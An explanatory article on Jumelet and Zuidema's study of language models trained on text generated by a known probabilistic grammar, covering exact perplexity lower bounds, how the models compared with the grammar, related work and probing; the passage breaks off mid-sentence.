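# Jaap Jumelet on interpreting language models trained on a known true distribution

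## Why train a language model on text whose source is known

In *Transparency at the Source* (2023), Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema trained several small language models, which are neural networks that predict words, on artificial English. They generated the text with a probabilistic grammar of more than two million rules, derived from real English sentences. Because they knew the grammar, they could calculate exactly how well the best possible model would predict the text. They could also compare what interpretability methods found in the models with the rules behind the data. Neither is possible with ordinary English, because nobody can write down the process that generates it.

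Jumelet was then a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, supervised by Zuidema. The paper appeared in the Findings volume of EMNLP 2023, a large conference on natural language processing, and became Chapter 8 of Jumelet's thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models*, defended in December 2024. Jumelet is now a postdoctoral researcher in the InCLow group at the University of Groningen.

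### The unknown best score

A language model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary for a given position in a text. A causal language model, such as GPT-2, uses only the preceding words, so it can generate text by repeatedly drawing a word from the predicted probabilities and adding it to the text. A masked language model, such as BERT, predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, which makes it awkward for generating text but useful for tasks that need a whole sentence at once. Jumelet and Zuidema trained both kinds.

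In either case, training means estimating the true distribution, the probabilities with which the source of the text produces each word or sentence. For natural text, the source is many people writing about many things, and the probabilities are unknown. Researchers therefore score a model indirectly, by its perplexity on text it has not seen. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gives to each word that occurs, and lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

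Even a perfect language model has a perplexity above 1, because language is not fully predictable. If a source continues "she fed the" with "cat" half the time and "dog" the other half, a model with exactly those probabilities has a perplexity of 2 on that word, and no model can do better on average. A model that gives "cat" 60 per cent and "dog" 40 per cent has a perplexity of about 2.04. Someone who knows the source can see that the second model is nearly perfect and can say where it errs.

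The first of Jumelet and Zuidema's two complaints is that, with natural text, nobody can tell exactly whether a model's remaining perplexity reflects its failings or the unpredictability of English. A researcher can report that one model has a lower perplexity than another, or that it does as well as a scaling law predicts for its size and training data. Claude Shannon estimated the predictability of English in 1951, but only approximately and letter by letter. For generated text, the perplexity of the true distribution is an exact lower bound on the model's perplexity.

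### The missing gold standard

The second complaint concerns interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network arrives at its output. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes for each word) to test whether they encode a given property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Another is feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output, often by removing or replacing a word and measuring how much the prediction changes. In Jumelet's example, a model has to choose a verb after "the keys to the cabinet", and an attribution method might show that "keys" makes "are" more likely while "cabinet" makes it less likely.

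That explanation seems plausible because a person choosing the verb would rely on "keys". But the model may have relied on some other cue, in which case the explanation is wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model really reached its output. Different attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction, and we would have to know how the model works to tell which of them is faithful. Jumelet remarks in the thesis that if we knew that, we would not need interpretability in the first place.

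Negative results are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents which noun is the subject of a verb. They train a probe, a small classifier, to identify the subject from the model's representations, and its accuracy is no better than chance. The model may not represent the subject at all and may choose verb forms by a simpler rule, such as matching the first noun in the sentence. Or the information may be there in a form that the probe is too small to extract, which would be a failure of the method. The researcher may also have been wrong to assume that predicting English fluently requires anything corresponding to the rule about subjects that linguists use to describe it.

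The researcher can also give the model pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb ("the keys to the cabinet are", "the keys to the cabinet is") and check which one it rates as more probable. If it reliably rates the grammatical one higher, something in the network does what the rule does. That narrows the possible explanations for the probe's failure, but the method could still be at fault, or the network could do this in a way no linguist has described.

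When the training text comes from a known grammar, anyone can look up whether a rule belongs to the language. Researchers can also measure whether a model has learned the rule's effects by comparing the model's probabilities with the grammar's at the words where the rule makes a difference. If the probabilities agree closely but a probe for the rule finds nothing, the probe is suspect.

This inference can fail because a network could match the grammar's probabilities without computing them the way the grammar does. Different sets of rules can generate the same sentences at the same rates. The grammar is therefore a gold standard for the data, but only indirect, though strong, evidence about the network. Knowing the grammar also doesn't rule out a problem described in Jumelet's thesis, that a probe can read out information the model doesn't use. Jumelet and Zuidema write that knowing the source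 lets them make "stronger assumptions about the cues the model must be relying on" than natural language would permit.

### Glass boxes, grey boxes and black boxes

Other researchers had already tried to avoid the circularity by testing interpretability methods on models they knew something about beforehand. Jumelet's thesis sorts these attempts by how much the researchers knew.

At one extreme is the glass-box model, which is fully understood because somebody built it by hand. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, built four of them by setting every weight directly instead of training the networks. (LSTMs are a type of recurrent network, common before the transformer architecture of GPT-2 and BERT replaced them.) The networks solved simple classification tasks on strings of symbols, using strategies that Hao had chosen. Hao then applied five attribution methods,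 and all five produced erroneous heatmaps. Because the networks' strategies were known, these errors could be traced to the attribution methods, whereas a strange heatmap from an ordinary model might accurately reflect something strange in the model.

The drawback of these networks is that their weights were set by hand. A method that fails on a tidy hand-made solution might do better or worse on the messier ones that training produces. Also, no one knows how to set the weights of a model of English by hand.

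Grey-box models are a compromise: they are trained in the ordinary way, but on data built to give researchers good grounds to believe which cues they use. For example, Bastings and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted words that give away the label in the data for text classifiers, such as models that label film reviews as positive or negative. If a model depends on such a word, known as a lexical shortcut, a faithful attribution method should rank it near the top. They tested many configurations of the four most popular methods and found that some that earlier work had dismissed could uncover shortcuts better than those it had recommended. But this approach gives researchers evidence only about the planted word, and how the model handles the rest of the text remains as obscure as before.

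The other way is to control the whole task. A researcher trains a network on a simple formal language, such as correctly nested brackets, until it can tell well-formed strings from slightly corrupted ones without mistakes. Since a perfect score is only possible with the rules of the language, the network must have captured them in some form. Jumelet and Zuidema did this in another 2023 paper, on methods that detect interactions between inputs. The researcher then knows that the network has learned everything that matters for the task, but a bracket language has only a handful of symbols and hardly resembles English. A perfect score also doesn't show how the network implements the rules, which is why the approach is called "grey box".

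Models trained on natural text are black boxes. They are the ones people want explained, and there are no guarantees about them whatever.

*Transparency at the Source* belongs with the grey-box approaches. Its models are ordinary trained transformers, and the assurance comes from knowing the source of their training data. Jumelet and Zuidema wanted to keep full control of that source while bringing the text much closer to real English. They also saw practical value in raising the complexity of the data gradually, since earlier work had to jump from toy languages straight to natural ones.

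### Why earlier artificial languages seemed too simple

Researchers usually generate such text with a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), a set of rewriting rules with probabilities. Generation starts from one symbol that stands for the whole sentence. A rule rewrites it as, say, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, other rules rewrite those, and the process ends when only words remain. Categories such as noun phrase and verb are the grammar's non-terminals. When several rules could rewrite the same category, the generator picks one at random according to their probabilities. Each sentence therefore comes with its syntax tree, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to build it.

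White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, wrote a small PCFG of this kind by hand, choosing the probabilities themselves and using invented words such as "povify" and "fusbenders". Six switches reversed the order of particular constituents, such as a verb and its object, which made 64 languages with the same sentences in different word orders. A difference in perplexity between two of the languages could then only come from word order. Transformers modelled some orders better than others, while the performance of LSTMs hardly varied. White and Cotterell acknowledged a trade-off between realism and control, and chose to maximise control.

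Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, used languages even less like English. Each arranged 500 meaningless symbols by a single rule: brackets that nest, brackets that may cross, or blocks of ten random symbols that immediately repeat. They trained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 on one of these languages and then on Wikipedia in English, Japanese or Basque, to find out which structure best prepared it for human language. Crossing brackets helped most in all three cases.

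Simplicity helps with questions like these because it isolates the one factor under study. It is a problem for testing interpretability methods, since a method may recover the rules of a bracket language merely because there is little else to find. It may be a problem even for questions about word order. Hopkins (2022), in *Towards More Natural Artificial Languages*, warned that conclusions from unrealistic artificial languages may not transfer to natural ones, and pointed to a specific defect in White and Cotterell's approach.

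The defect of a simple PCFG is that it is context-free, meaning that a rule for rewriting a category applies in the same way whatever the surrounding words are. Jumelet and Zuidema illustrate this with dogs and cats. The grammar's rules can list "dog" as a noun and "bark" as a verb, but they don't make barking more likely for dogs than for cats. If a grammar has two nouns, "dogs" and "cats", and two verbs, "bark" and "purr", all with probability one half, it produces each of the four possible sentences a quarter of the time, including "cats bark". Hopkins makes the same point with drinking water and drinking food. Linguists call the missing property selectional preference, the tendency of words to occur with particular other words, and much of the predictability of real text depends on it.

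Hopkins addressed this by drawing words from a hierarchy of Pitman-Yor processes. In these random processes, each draw either repeats an earlier word or introduces a new one, and words that have been drawn more often are more likely to be repeated. If each verb has its own process for choosing objects, some objects soon appear with it more often than others. This brought the statistics of word pairs much closer to those of real corpora. For the share of adjective-noun pairs that occur exactly once, the average gap between artificial corpora and held-out natural text was 0.094 for a baseline grammar and 0.013 for Hopkins's.

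Jumelet and Zuidema still considered all these grammars fairly simple, with much smaller vocabularies and shorter sentences than natural language. Hopkins's verbs occur more often with certain objects, but those pairings are random, and a person still has to write the syntax. Instead of writing a grammar by hand, Jumelet and Zuidema had an algorithm learn one from a large collection of parsed English sentences. The algorithm split categories such as noun and verb into finer ones wherever that made the real sentences more probable, so the rules could capture some of the ways words occur together in English.

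## How the grammar was built and how exact probabilities are computed from it

### Learning the rules from parsed novels

Jumelet and Zuidema started from an existing treebank, a collection of sentences with their syntax trees. It was made by running an automatic parser on BookCorpus, a large collection of novels. They used 500,000 of its sentences, the most their algorithm could handle in 32 GB of memory.

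The simplest way to get a PCFG from a treebank is to count how often each rule occurs. If 30 per cent of noun phrases consist of a determiner and a noun, the rule that produces them gets a probability of 0.3. But Petrov, Barrett and colleagues (2006) point out in *Learning Accurate, Compact, and Interpretable Tree Annotation* that such a grammar describes English poorly. For example, it has a single category for all noun phrases, so it treats subjects and objects alike, although "he" is common as a subject and "him" as an object.

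To fix this, they split the grammar's categories automatically, a method called state splitting. They first rewrite the trees so that no category has more than two children, adding intermediate categories where necessary. Then they repeat a cycle of three steps. First, they split every category in two, adding a little random noise so that the halves differ. Next, they retrain the grammar. The treebank labels a word as a noun but not as one of the two new kinds of noun, so the algorithm estimates how probable each kind is at each place in the trees, recalculates the rule probabilities from those estimates, and repeats. Finally, they estimate how much less probable the trees would become without each split, and undo the half of the splits that matter least.

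The categories that survive often make linguistic sense. When Petrov and colleagues trained a grammar on newspaper text, the determiners first split into a group around "the" and "a" and a group around "this", "that" and "some". Later cycles separated "the" from "a". Among present-tense verbs, "says" and "adds" ended up in one category and "believes" and "thinks" in another. The comma kept a single category because it is always written the same way.

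Splitting also helps the grammar avoid implausible combinations such as barking cats. Phrase categories split along with word categories, so a rule can join a particular kind of noun phrase to a particular kind of verb phrase. If the algorithm separated "dogs" from "cats" and "bark" from "purr", the grammar could make barking dogs and purring cats more probable. It would still be context-free, because the categories themselves would contain the information about a word's neighbours. But a few hundred categories have to cover tens of thousands of words, so the grammar can capture preferences only between groups of words.

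Jumelet and Zuidema ran five cycles, which turned 96 categories into 718. Without the merging step, there would have been about 3,000. They discarded rules with a probability below one in a hundred million and were left with about 2.5 million:

- 2.22 million rules that rewrite a category as a word
- 272,000 that rewrite a category as two others
- 13,000 that rewrite a category as one other

The vocabulary has 54,497 distinct words, so on average about 40 categories can produce any given word.

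The automatic parser made mistakes that carried over into the grammar. They make the generated text less like English, but the probabilities are still exact because the text is generated from the grammar itself.

From this grammar, Jumelet and Zuidema generated 7.5 million training sentences with 97 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), or about 13 per sentence. They kept only sentences of 6 to 25 tokens and did not remove duplicates, since doing so would have made common sentences too rare. Some of the sentences could pass for English, such as "Her mouth wasn't very close." Others have recognisable syntax at best, such as "Josh kept departing thirty hundred alibis no king."

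### Probabilities from left to right

For a text of n words, perplexity is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) × ln P(text) )

The perplexity formula printed in the paper and in Jumelet's thesis lacks the minus sign. This must be a slip in the text rather than in the calculations, because perplexity could never exceed 1 without the minus sign, and all the values they report are far above 1. *SLING* (2022), a set of tests of how well language models know Chinese, gives the formula correctly.

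To calculate the lower bound, we need the grammar's probability for each word given the same context as the model. A toy grammar shows how this works. Its sentences have two words, and some of the words can be either a noun (N) or a verb (V):

- S → N V (0.6) or V N (0.4)
- N → dogs (0.5), fish (0.3) or watch (0.2)
- V → swim (0.6), fish (0.1) or watch (0.3)

The sentence "fish watch" has two possible trees. The tree with "fish" as the noun has probability 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the tree with "fish" as the verb has probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008. The probability of the sentence is their sum, 0.062.

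For causal models, Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, explains how to get the matching predictions from a grammar. The prefix probability of a string of words is the total probability of all sentences that begin with it. Dividing the prefix probabilities of two successive strings gives the probability of the next word:

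P(next word | words so far) = P(prefix with the next word) / P(prefix without it)

In the toy grammar, the prefix "fish" has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22. The prefix "fish watch" is a whole sentence, with a probability of 0.062. So the probability of "watch" after "fish" is 0.062 / 0.22 = 0.282. Multiplying the two predictions, 0.22 and 0.282, gives the probability of the sentence. Its perplexity is 0.062 to the power −1/2, or 4.02.

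A realistic grammar generates too many sentences beginning with "the" to list, so Stolcke's algorithm processes the words from left to right and tracks every partly finished rule that fits them so far. At each position, it predicts which rules could come next, discards those that don't match the next word, and, whenever a phrase is complete, returns to the larger rule that contains it. The probabilities of the surviving partial analyses add up to the prefix probability. In the toy grammar, two analyses survive after "fish", one with "fish" as a noun and a verb still to come (0.18), and one with "fish" as a verb and a noun still to come (0.04).

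Jumelet and Zuidema used an existing implementation of this algorithm, EarleyX, which they call "painfully slow" on a grammar of this size, so they could compute the causal bound on a sample of only 1,100 token probabilities. Faster algorithms appeared in the same year, too late for the paper.

### Probabilities from both sides

Multiplying a masked model's predictions for all the words doesn't give the probability of the sentence, because each word serves both as a prediction and as evidence for the other words. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, note that there is no direct way to get a sentence's probability from such a model. Researchers use a substitute that Salazar and colleagues proposed in *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019). They hide each word in turn, take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden word, and add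 up the results. Pseudo-perplexity is this sum turned into a perplexity:

pseudo-PPL = exp( −(1/n) × Σᵢ ln P(wᵢ | all the other words) )

Kauf and Ivanova found that the score is too high when a model splits rare words into pieces, because the visible pieces make the hidden one easier to predict. Jumelet and Zuidema avoided the problem by treating every word as a single token.

They still needed the grammar's own probability for a hidden word. One could put each of the 54,497 words in the gap and calculate the probability of every resulting sentence, but this would be very slow. They derived a formula that needs only two kinds of probability, both from a standard method called the inside-outside algorithm:

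- The inside probability βⱼ(p,q) is the probability that category j produces exactly the words from position p to position q, given that it covers those positions.
- The outside probability αⱼ(p,q) is the probability that the grammar produces all the words before p and after q, with category j covering the gap.

The algorithm calculates inside probabilities from the bottom of the tree up. For a single word, the inside probability is that of the rule that produces the word. If one category can be rewritten as another single category, such chains count too. For a longer stretch, the algorithm takes every rule and every point where the stretch could divide in two, multiplies the rule's probability by the inside probabilities of the two parts, and adds up the results. It then calculates outside probabilities from the top down. Because it reuses results for shorter stretches, it doesn't have to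 list all the possible trees, whose number grows exponentially with sentence length.

The formula for a hidden word at position i then follows in four steps.

1. Some category j must have produced the hidden word, so we add up the possibilities: P(wᵢ | others) = Σⱼ P(wᵢ and j | others).
2. Each term is the probability of the category given the other words, times the probability of the word given the category and the other words.
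3. In a context-free grammar, the choice of word depends only on its category, so the probability of the word is simply βⱼ(i,i).
4. The outside probability αⱼ(i,i) is the joint probability of category j and all the other words. Dividing it by the sum over all categories gives the probability of the category given the other words.

Together, these steps give

P(wᵢ | others) = Σⱼ βⱼ(i,i) × αⱼ(i,i) / Σₖ αₖ(i,i)

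The outside probabilities at a position don't depend on the word there, so in principle a single run of the algorithm gives the probability of every possible word at every position in the sentence.

Suppose "fish" is hidden in "fish watch". The outside probability of a noun in first position is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, since "watch" would then be a verb. For a verb in first position, it is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Dividing each by their sum, 0.26, gives a 69.2 per cent chance that the hidden word is a noun and 30.8 per cent that it is a verb. The probability of "fish" is therefore 0.3 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.238. When "watch" is hidden, the only other word is the one before it, so the probability of "watch" is 0.282, as in the causal case. The pseudo-perplexity is (0.238 × 0.282) to the power −1/2, or 3.86.

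This is lower than the causal perplexity of 4.02 because of the first word. Without any context, there is a 60 per cent chance that the sentence starts with a noun. Knowing that "watch" comes second raises this to 69.2 per cent, and "fish" is more common as a noun than as a verb.

Extra context can also lower the probability of the correct word. In "dogs fish", knowing the second word lowers the probability of "dogs" from 0.30 to 0.167, because "fish" is usually a noun, which suggests that the first word is a verb. But on average, more context can only reduce uncertainty. Over all the sentences of the toy grammar, the lower bound is 3.47 for causal prediction and 3.08 for masked prediction. The difference is much larger for Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar, where the bound is 183.1 for causal prediction and 63.9 for masked prediction.

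### What the lower bound guarantees

The bound holds on average over everything the grammar can generate. If P is the true distribution and Q is any model's distribution, then

−Σ P(x) ln Q(x) ≥ −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

and the two sides are equal only if the model matches the true distribution. The inequality doesn't hold for every sample. If the test text happened to be just "fish watch", a model that always predicted that sentence would have a perplexity of 1, well below the grammar's 4.02, though it would fail on any other text. On a large sample, a model is very unlikely to beat the grammar by luck. With 1,100 tokens there is more room for chance, so Jumelet and Zuidema's causal bound is less certain than their masked one.

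The formulas are exact, but Jumelet and Zuidema used a shortcut to compute the masked probabilities faster. They first analysed each sentence with a coarse version of the grammar, then ignored categories that were extremely improbable under this analysis. They didn't expect this pruning to have a noticeable effect, but they didn't test it rigorously.

If the coarse analysis includes the hidden word, it may rule out categories that can't produce that word. In "dogs watch", for instance, it would rule out a verb in first position, and the probability of "dogs" would be 0.5 instead of 0.346. The masked bound would then be too low, and the models would seem further from it than they are. The paper doesn't explain how the pruning treated the hidden position.

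The limit on sentence length also causes a small mismatch between the corpus and the grammar's left-to-right probabilities. The grammar can produce sentences outside the limit, such as ones of three or forty words, and these probabilities allow for them. A causal model trained on the corpus can learn that no sentence ends after three words, so it could in principle do slightly better than the calculated bound. The limit doesn't affect the masked probabilities, because every way of filling a gap gives a sentence of the same length.

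Rare words probably give the grammar an advantage over the models. The models' vocabulary has only 23,921 entries, and a placeholder replaces every other word. Jumelet and Zuidema excluded these words when scoring predictions, but they still appear in the context of other words. There, the grammar's probabilities can depend on the actual word, while the model's can depend only on the placeholder.

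### Can a transformer do this calculation?

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) independently found the same formula for hidden words in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* They also proved that no method can predict hidden words in PCFG text better than the inside-outside algorithm. A masked model that learned such text perfectly would therefore produce the same probabilities as the algorithm, though not necessarily by running it.

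They first showed how to build a transformer that runs the algorithm. Its early layers calculate inside probabilities for longer and longer stretches of the sentence, and its later layers calculate the outside probabilities. To handle 25-word sentences with an English grammar of 1,600 categories, it would need about 50 layers, each with 1,600 attention heads (the components that pass information between words), and 80,000 numbers to represent each word. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 768 numbers per word.

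Zhao and colleagues also designed a much smaller, approximate version by keeping only the most frequent categories and compressing the calculations. It needed 15 heads per layer and 1,275 numbers per word, but still 51 layers. The approximation raised the perplexity on generated text from 50.8 to 55.5. It also recovered the phrases in real sentences less accurately, with an F1 score of 71.3 out of 100, compared with 78.8 for the full algorithm. The F1 score penalises both missed and wrongly proposed phrases.

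A theoretical design doesn't show what training produces, so they also trained masked models on 10 million sentences from a PCFG and applied probes to them. On generated text, the best probe recovered the phrases with an F1 score of about 74, compared with about 82 for the inside-outside algorithm. Probes on the models' input layer, before any processing of context, scored below 41, so the trained models had learned much of the sentence structure.

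Other probes predicted one of the algorithm's intermediate results, the probability that a given stretch of words forms a phrase. The predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with the true values for stretches of two words and 0.77 for stretches of ten. However, a probe can also score well by memorising. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the true values with random numbers assigned to pairs of words, the same kind of probe still reached 0.66 for two words and 0.68 for ten. The evidence is therefore fairly strong for short phrases and weak for long ones.

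Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use a very different mechanism that happens to contain this information. In their design, each layer handles stretches of one fixed length, but the attention heads within a single layer of the trained models covered a range of distances. Their proof also applies only to masked models, and they left causal models such as GPT for future work.

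## How close the trained models came to the grammar, and what a probe found in them

### How natural the generated text was

Jumelet and Zuidema compared the generated text with the parsed novels it was based on to see how much of English the grammar had preserved. As a baseline, they used text generated by a plain grammar of the same treebank, with no split categories.

The generated corpora had word frequencies like those of natural language. In natural languages, a word's frequency falls with its rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law. The word of rank r has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/(r + β)^α, where α and β are constants fitted to the text. All three corpora followed this curve with almost the same constants. The generated ones followed it more closely than the novels did, because the rare words in real text scatter further from the curve.

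Sentence lengths matched the novels less well. Both grammars produced too many short sentences, though the split grammar came closer than the plain one. Jumelet and Zuidema could have removed some of the short sentences, but then the corpus would no longer have followed the grammar's probabilities.

To test whether the right words occurred together, they counted sequences of one, two or more words and correlated the counts with those in the treebank. For single words, both grammars matched the treebank better than its two halves matched each other. For longer sequences, the split grammar did better than the plain one, so splitting had captured some of the tendency of particular words to occur together.

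Jumelet and Zuidema trained two models on the 500,000 original sentences and got perplexities of 41.1 for DeBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and 115.0 for GPT-2. The same architectures did worse on text generated from the grammar, with perplexities of 71.1 and 192.8, despite training on fifteen times as many sentences. Jumelet and Zuidema infer that real sentences contain cues that the grammar lost.

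The lower bounds of 63.9 and 183.1 show that the generated text is less predictable than the novels, not just harder to learn. Even a perfect model of the generated text would predict each word with less certainty than these imperfect models of real text. Some of the difference may be due to length, since longer sentences give a model more context. Jumelet and Zuidema did not identify which cues had disappeared, but they suggested testing the models on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical.

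### The distance to the bound

The main experiment used five small transformers, each with eight layers and trained on a single pass through the 7.5 million generated sentences. RoBERTa is a variant of BERT, and OPT is a causal model similar to GPT-2.

| Objective | Model | Perplexity | Above the bound | R² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Grammar (lower bound) | 63.9 | | | |
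| Masked | BERT | 71.9 | 12.5% | 0.927 | 0.969 |
| Masked | RoBERTa | 71.8 | 12.4% | 0.927 | 0.969 |
| Masked | DeBERTa | 71.1 | 11.3% | 0.930 | 0.970 |
| Causal | Grammar (lower bound) | 183.1 | | | |
| Causal | GPT-2 | 192.8 | 5.3% | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Causal | OPT | 194.2 | 6.1% | 0.967 | 0.983 |

R² is the share of the variation in the grammar's log probabilities that the model's log probabilities predict. The rank correlation measures how similarly the model and the grammar rank the words by probability. Both are high for all five models.

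The natural logarithm of the ratio of a model's perplexity to the bound gives the model's average excess loss per word in nats. The excess is ln(71.1/63.9) = 0.107 nats for DeBERTa and ln(192.8/183.1) = 0.052 nats for GPT-2.

In the paper's table, the architectures hardly differ. The three masked models are within about one percentage point of each other, and so are the two causal models. The training objectives differ more, with the masked models about twice as far from their bound as the causal models are from theirs. The abstract, however, describes striking differences between architectures as well as between training objectives.

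Part of that difference may come from the setup. The pruning described earlier may have made the masked bound too low. Masked models also receive placeholders for rare words on both sides of a gap, while causal models receive them only on the left. The causal models were also somewhat larger, with 12.7 and 15.6 million parameters compared with 9.5 to 10.7 million for the masked models.

The causal figures also rest on only 1,100 token probabilities. If log probabilities typically vary by about 3 nats from word to word, an average over 1,100 words has a standard error of about 0.09 nats, which is more than the entire gap between GPT-2 and its bound. Most of this error cancels out if the model and the grammar are scored on the same words, because their log probabilities are closely correlated (R² of 0.97). The standard error of the gap would then be about 0.016 nats. On this rough estimate,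 GPT-2 is closer to its bound than DeBERTa is to its own, but GPT-2's true gap could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent.

A larger sample may now be feasible. *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn any grammar into a slightly larger one that generates exactly the beginnings of the original sentences. Any ordinary parser can then calculate prefix probabilities, and this may include the fast parser that Jumelet and Zuidema used for masked prediction.

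### More data and more layers

Jumelet and Zuidema also varied the size of the corpus from 10,000 to 7.5 million sentences. To compare masked and causal models, they divided each model's perplexity by its bound. Masked models stopped improving at about 500,000 sentences. Causal models improved more slowly, but they kept improving with more data and ended up closer to their bound.

The plateau may be partly due to the limit on training time. Each run lasted at most 15,000 steps. If each step covered 64 sentences, as in the main experiment, a model trained on at most 960,000 sentences, however large its corpus was.

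In another experiment, they trained DeBERTa models with 1 to 20 layers on the full corpus. Deeper models did better, and perplexity fell steadily with the amount of computation, much as it does in large models of natural text. A considerable gap remained, but the models showed no sign of overfitting, so even larger ones would probably have come closer to the grammar.

### Errors that perplexity hides

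Because perplexity is an average, a model can come within a few per cent of the bound and still be badly wrong about rare sentences. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, looked for such errors a year before Jumelet and Zuidema's paper. Instead of a grammar, they used a medium-sized GPT-2, which they trained on 1.5 million sentences from the web, and treated its output as the language to be learned. Multiplying the probabilities this network gives to each word in a sentence gives the sentence's exact probability. They then trained new models on a million generated sentences and compared these models' probabilities with the GPT-2's on 500,000 others.

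On average, the new models gave the sentences too little probability, which the inequality behind the lower bound guarantees for any imperfect model. The rarer a sentence was, the more the models underestimated its probability, and they did not make up for this by overestimating common sentences. Some of the missing probability had gone to garbled text. When LeBrun and colleagues repeatedly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced words at random, the models soon overestimated the probability of the results. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the underestimation, but the improvement levelled off before the underestimation disappeared.

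Small losses per word also add up over a sentence. At 0.052 nats per word, Jumelet and Zuidema's GPT-2 loses about 0.67 nats over 13 words, so it typically gives a sentence of that length about half its true probability.

A neural source can produce more natural text than a grammar, but it has no rules to compare with what a probe finds. LeBrun and colleagues also suspected that their generated language was less structured than a real one, and called for similar experiments with more explicitly structured sources, of which Jumelet and Zuidema's grammar is an example.

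A model can also miss a regularity completely. In *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026) built a language from the numbers zero to two million, written in English words. They trained small GPT-2-style models on numbers drawn from various distributions and measured each model's remaining divergence from the true distribution, which is zero for a perfect match. They call this evaluation the first of its kind, although both earlier studies had compared trained models with exact probabilities.

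When all numbers were equally likely, the divergence fell from 0.228 at the first checkpoint to 0.004 at the last. It also fell close to zero, from 0.427 to 0.007, when the probability rose and fell in a cycle of ten, because the last word of a number usually shows where it is in the cycle. With a cycle of three, the divergence rose slightly, from 0.688 to 0.732, and the model treated all the numbers as about equally likely. To learn this pattern, it needed to work out remainders after division by three, which the wording of a number doesn't show.

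The models also gave too much probability to short numbers such as "one", which often occur inside longer numbers. They had learned that these words were common, but had not fully learned that the words were rarely a complete number.

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) explain why a model can score well overall while failing on one part of a grammar. They proved that a model's divergence from a grammar is the sum of its divergences on the grammar's parts (such as everything a particular category can generate), each weighted by how often that part occurs. A rare construction therefore adds little to the total, however badly the model handles it.

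They found an example in a small transformer trained on nested brackets. Its average loss was very low, and it stayed accurate when they lengthened the preceding text without nesting it more deeply. Its errors grew when they added levels of nesting, even though the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in both cases. Jumelet and Zuidema did not break down their results by nesting depth, so their averages could hide similar errors.

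### What the models learned first

At checkpoints throughout training, Jumelet and Zuidema measured the average difference between DeBERTa's log probabilities and the grammar's for seven broad word classes. DeBERTa's probabilities for punctuation and pronouns were close to the grammar's from the first checkpoints on, and other classes took longer. The researchers suggest that punctuation is easy because it depends more on position than on the surrounding words, since most sentences end with a full stop and quotation marks usually come at the start or end. For pronouns, it probably helps that there are few of them and that they are very common.

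Later experiments with much smaller grammars had conflicting results on whether models learn a grammar piece by piece. Schulz and colleagues' transformers improved on all parts of a grammar at the same time. The model in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) learned broad categories of symbols by training step 24,000, their subdivisions by step 69,000 and the finest distinctions by step 134,000.

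Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, also found that models learned in distinct stages. The grammars had three levels of rules and only eight symbols at each level, but their sentences were ambiguous in places, so a model had to work out which symbols belonged together. GPT-2-style models were trained to predict the last symbol of each sentence. Their loss fell in steps, levelling off at three values that Parley could calculate in advance: the best possible using only the last few symbols, then the best possible using two levels of rules, and finally the lower bound for the whole grammar. As a model reached each stage, probes became able to identify the category it needed to get there.

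These models therefore closed the gap that Jumelet and Zuidema's models left, but on a far easier task. The last checkpoint that Parley probed had processed about 268 million sentences of a language with eight words, while Jumelet and Zuidema's models were trained on 7.5 million sentences of a language with more than 54,000 words.

Schulz and colleagues point out that earlier work showing that models learn in stages, which Parley builds on, used grammars without recursion and tested only the last symbol. Those two features can't fully explain the stages, because the models in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) also had to predict the last symbol, and they learned a dense grammar in two stages but a sparse one all at once. The order in which a model learns therefore depends on details of the grammar, and Jumelet and Zuidema tested only one grammar.

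### The part-of-speech probe

To find out what DeBERTa had learned, Jumelet and Zuidema trained a probe to identify each word's part of speech from the model's representations. The correct answers came from the syntax trees that had generated the sentences. A probe could do well by memorising that "dog" is a noun, so they tested it only on words that were not in its training data, which meant it had to rely on something that different nouns have in common.

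The probe reached about 90 per cent accuracy. It did so from around the third of the eight layers and after 40 per cent of training. In the original BERT, information about parts of speech weakens in the upper layers, which seem to represent the meaning of the sentence instead. In Jumelet and Zuidema's DeBERTa, it stayed equally strong up to the top layer. They attribute this to the artificial text, in which syntax matters more because many other cues are missing.

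Jumelet and Zuidema used only the tree that had generated each sentence, and so ignored ambiguity. In the toy grammar described earlier, "fish watch" is a noun followed by a verb in 87 per cent of cases and a verb followed by a noun in the other 13. An ideal probe would favour the first analysis, and would be marked wrong whenever the second had produced the sentence. The highest possible accuracy may therefore be below 100 per cent, and one could calculate it exactly from the grammar. They did not expect ambiguity to have a noticeable effect, but did not test this rigorously.

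They then compared the probability that the probe gave to the correct part of speech with three other quantities:

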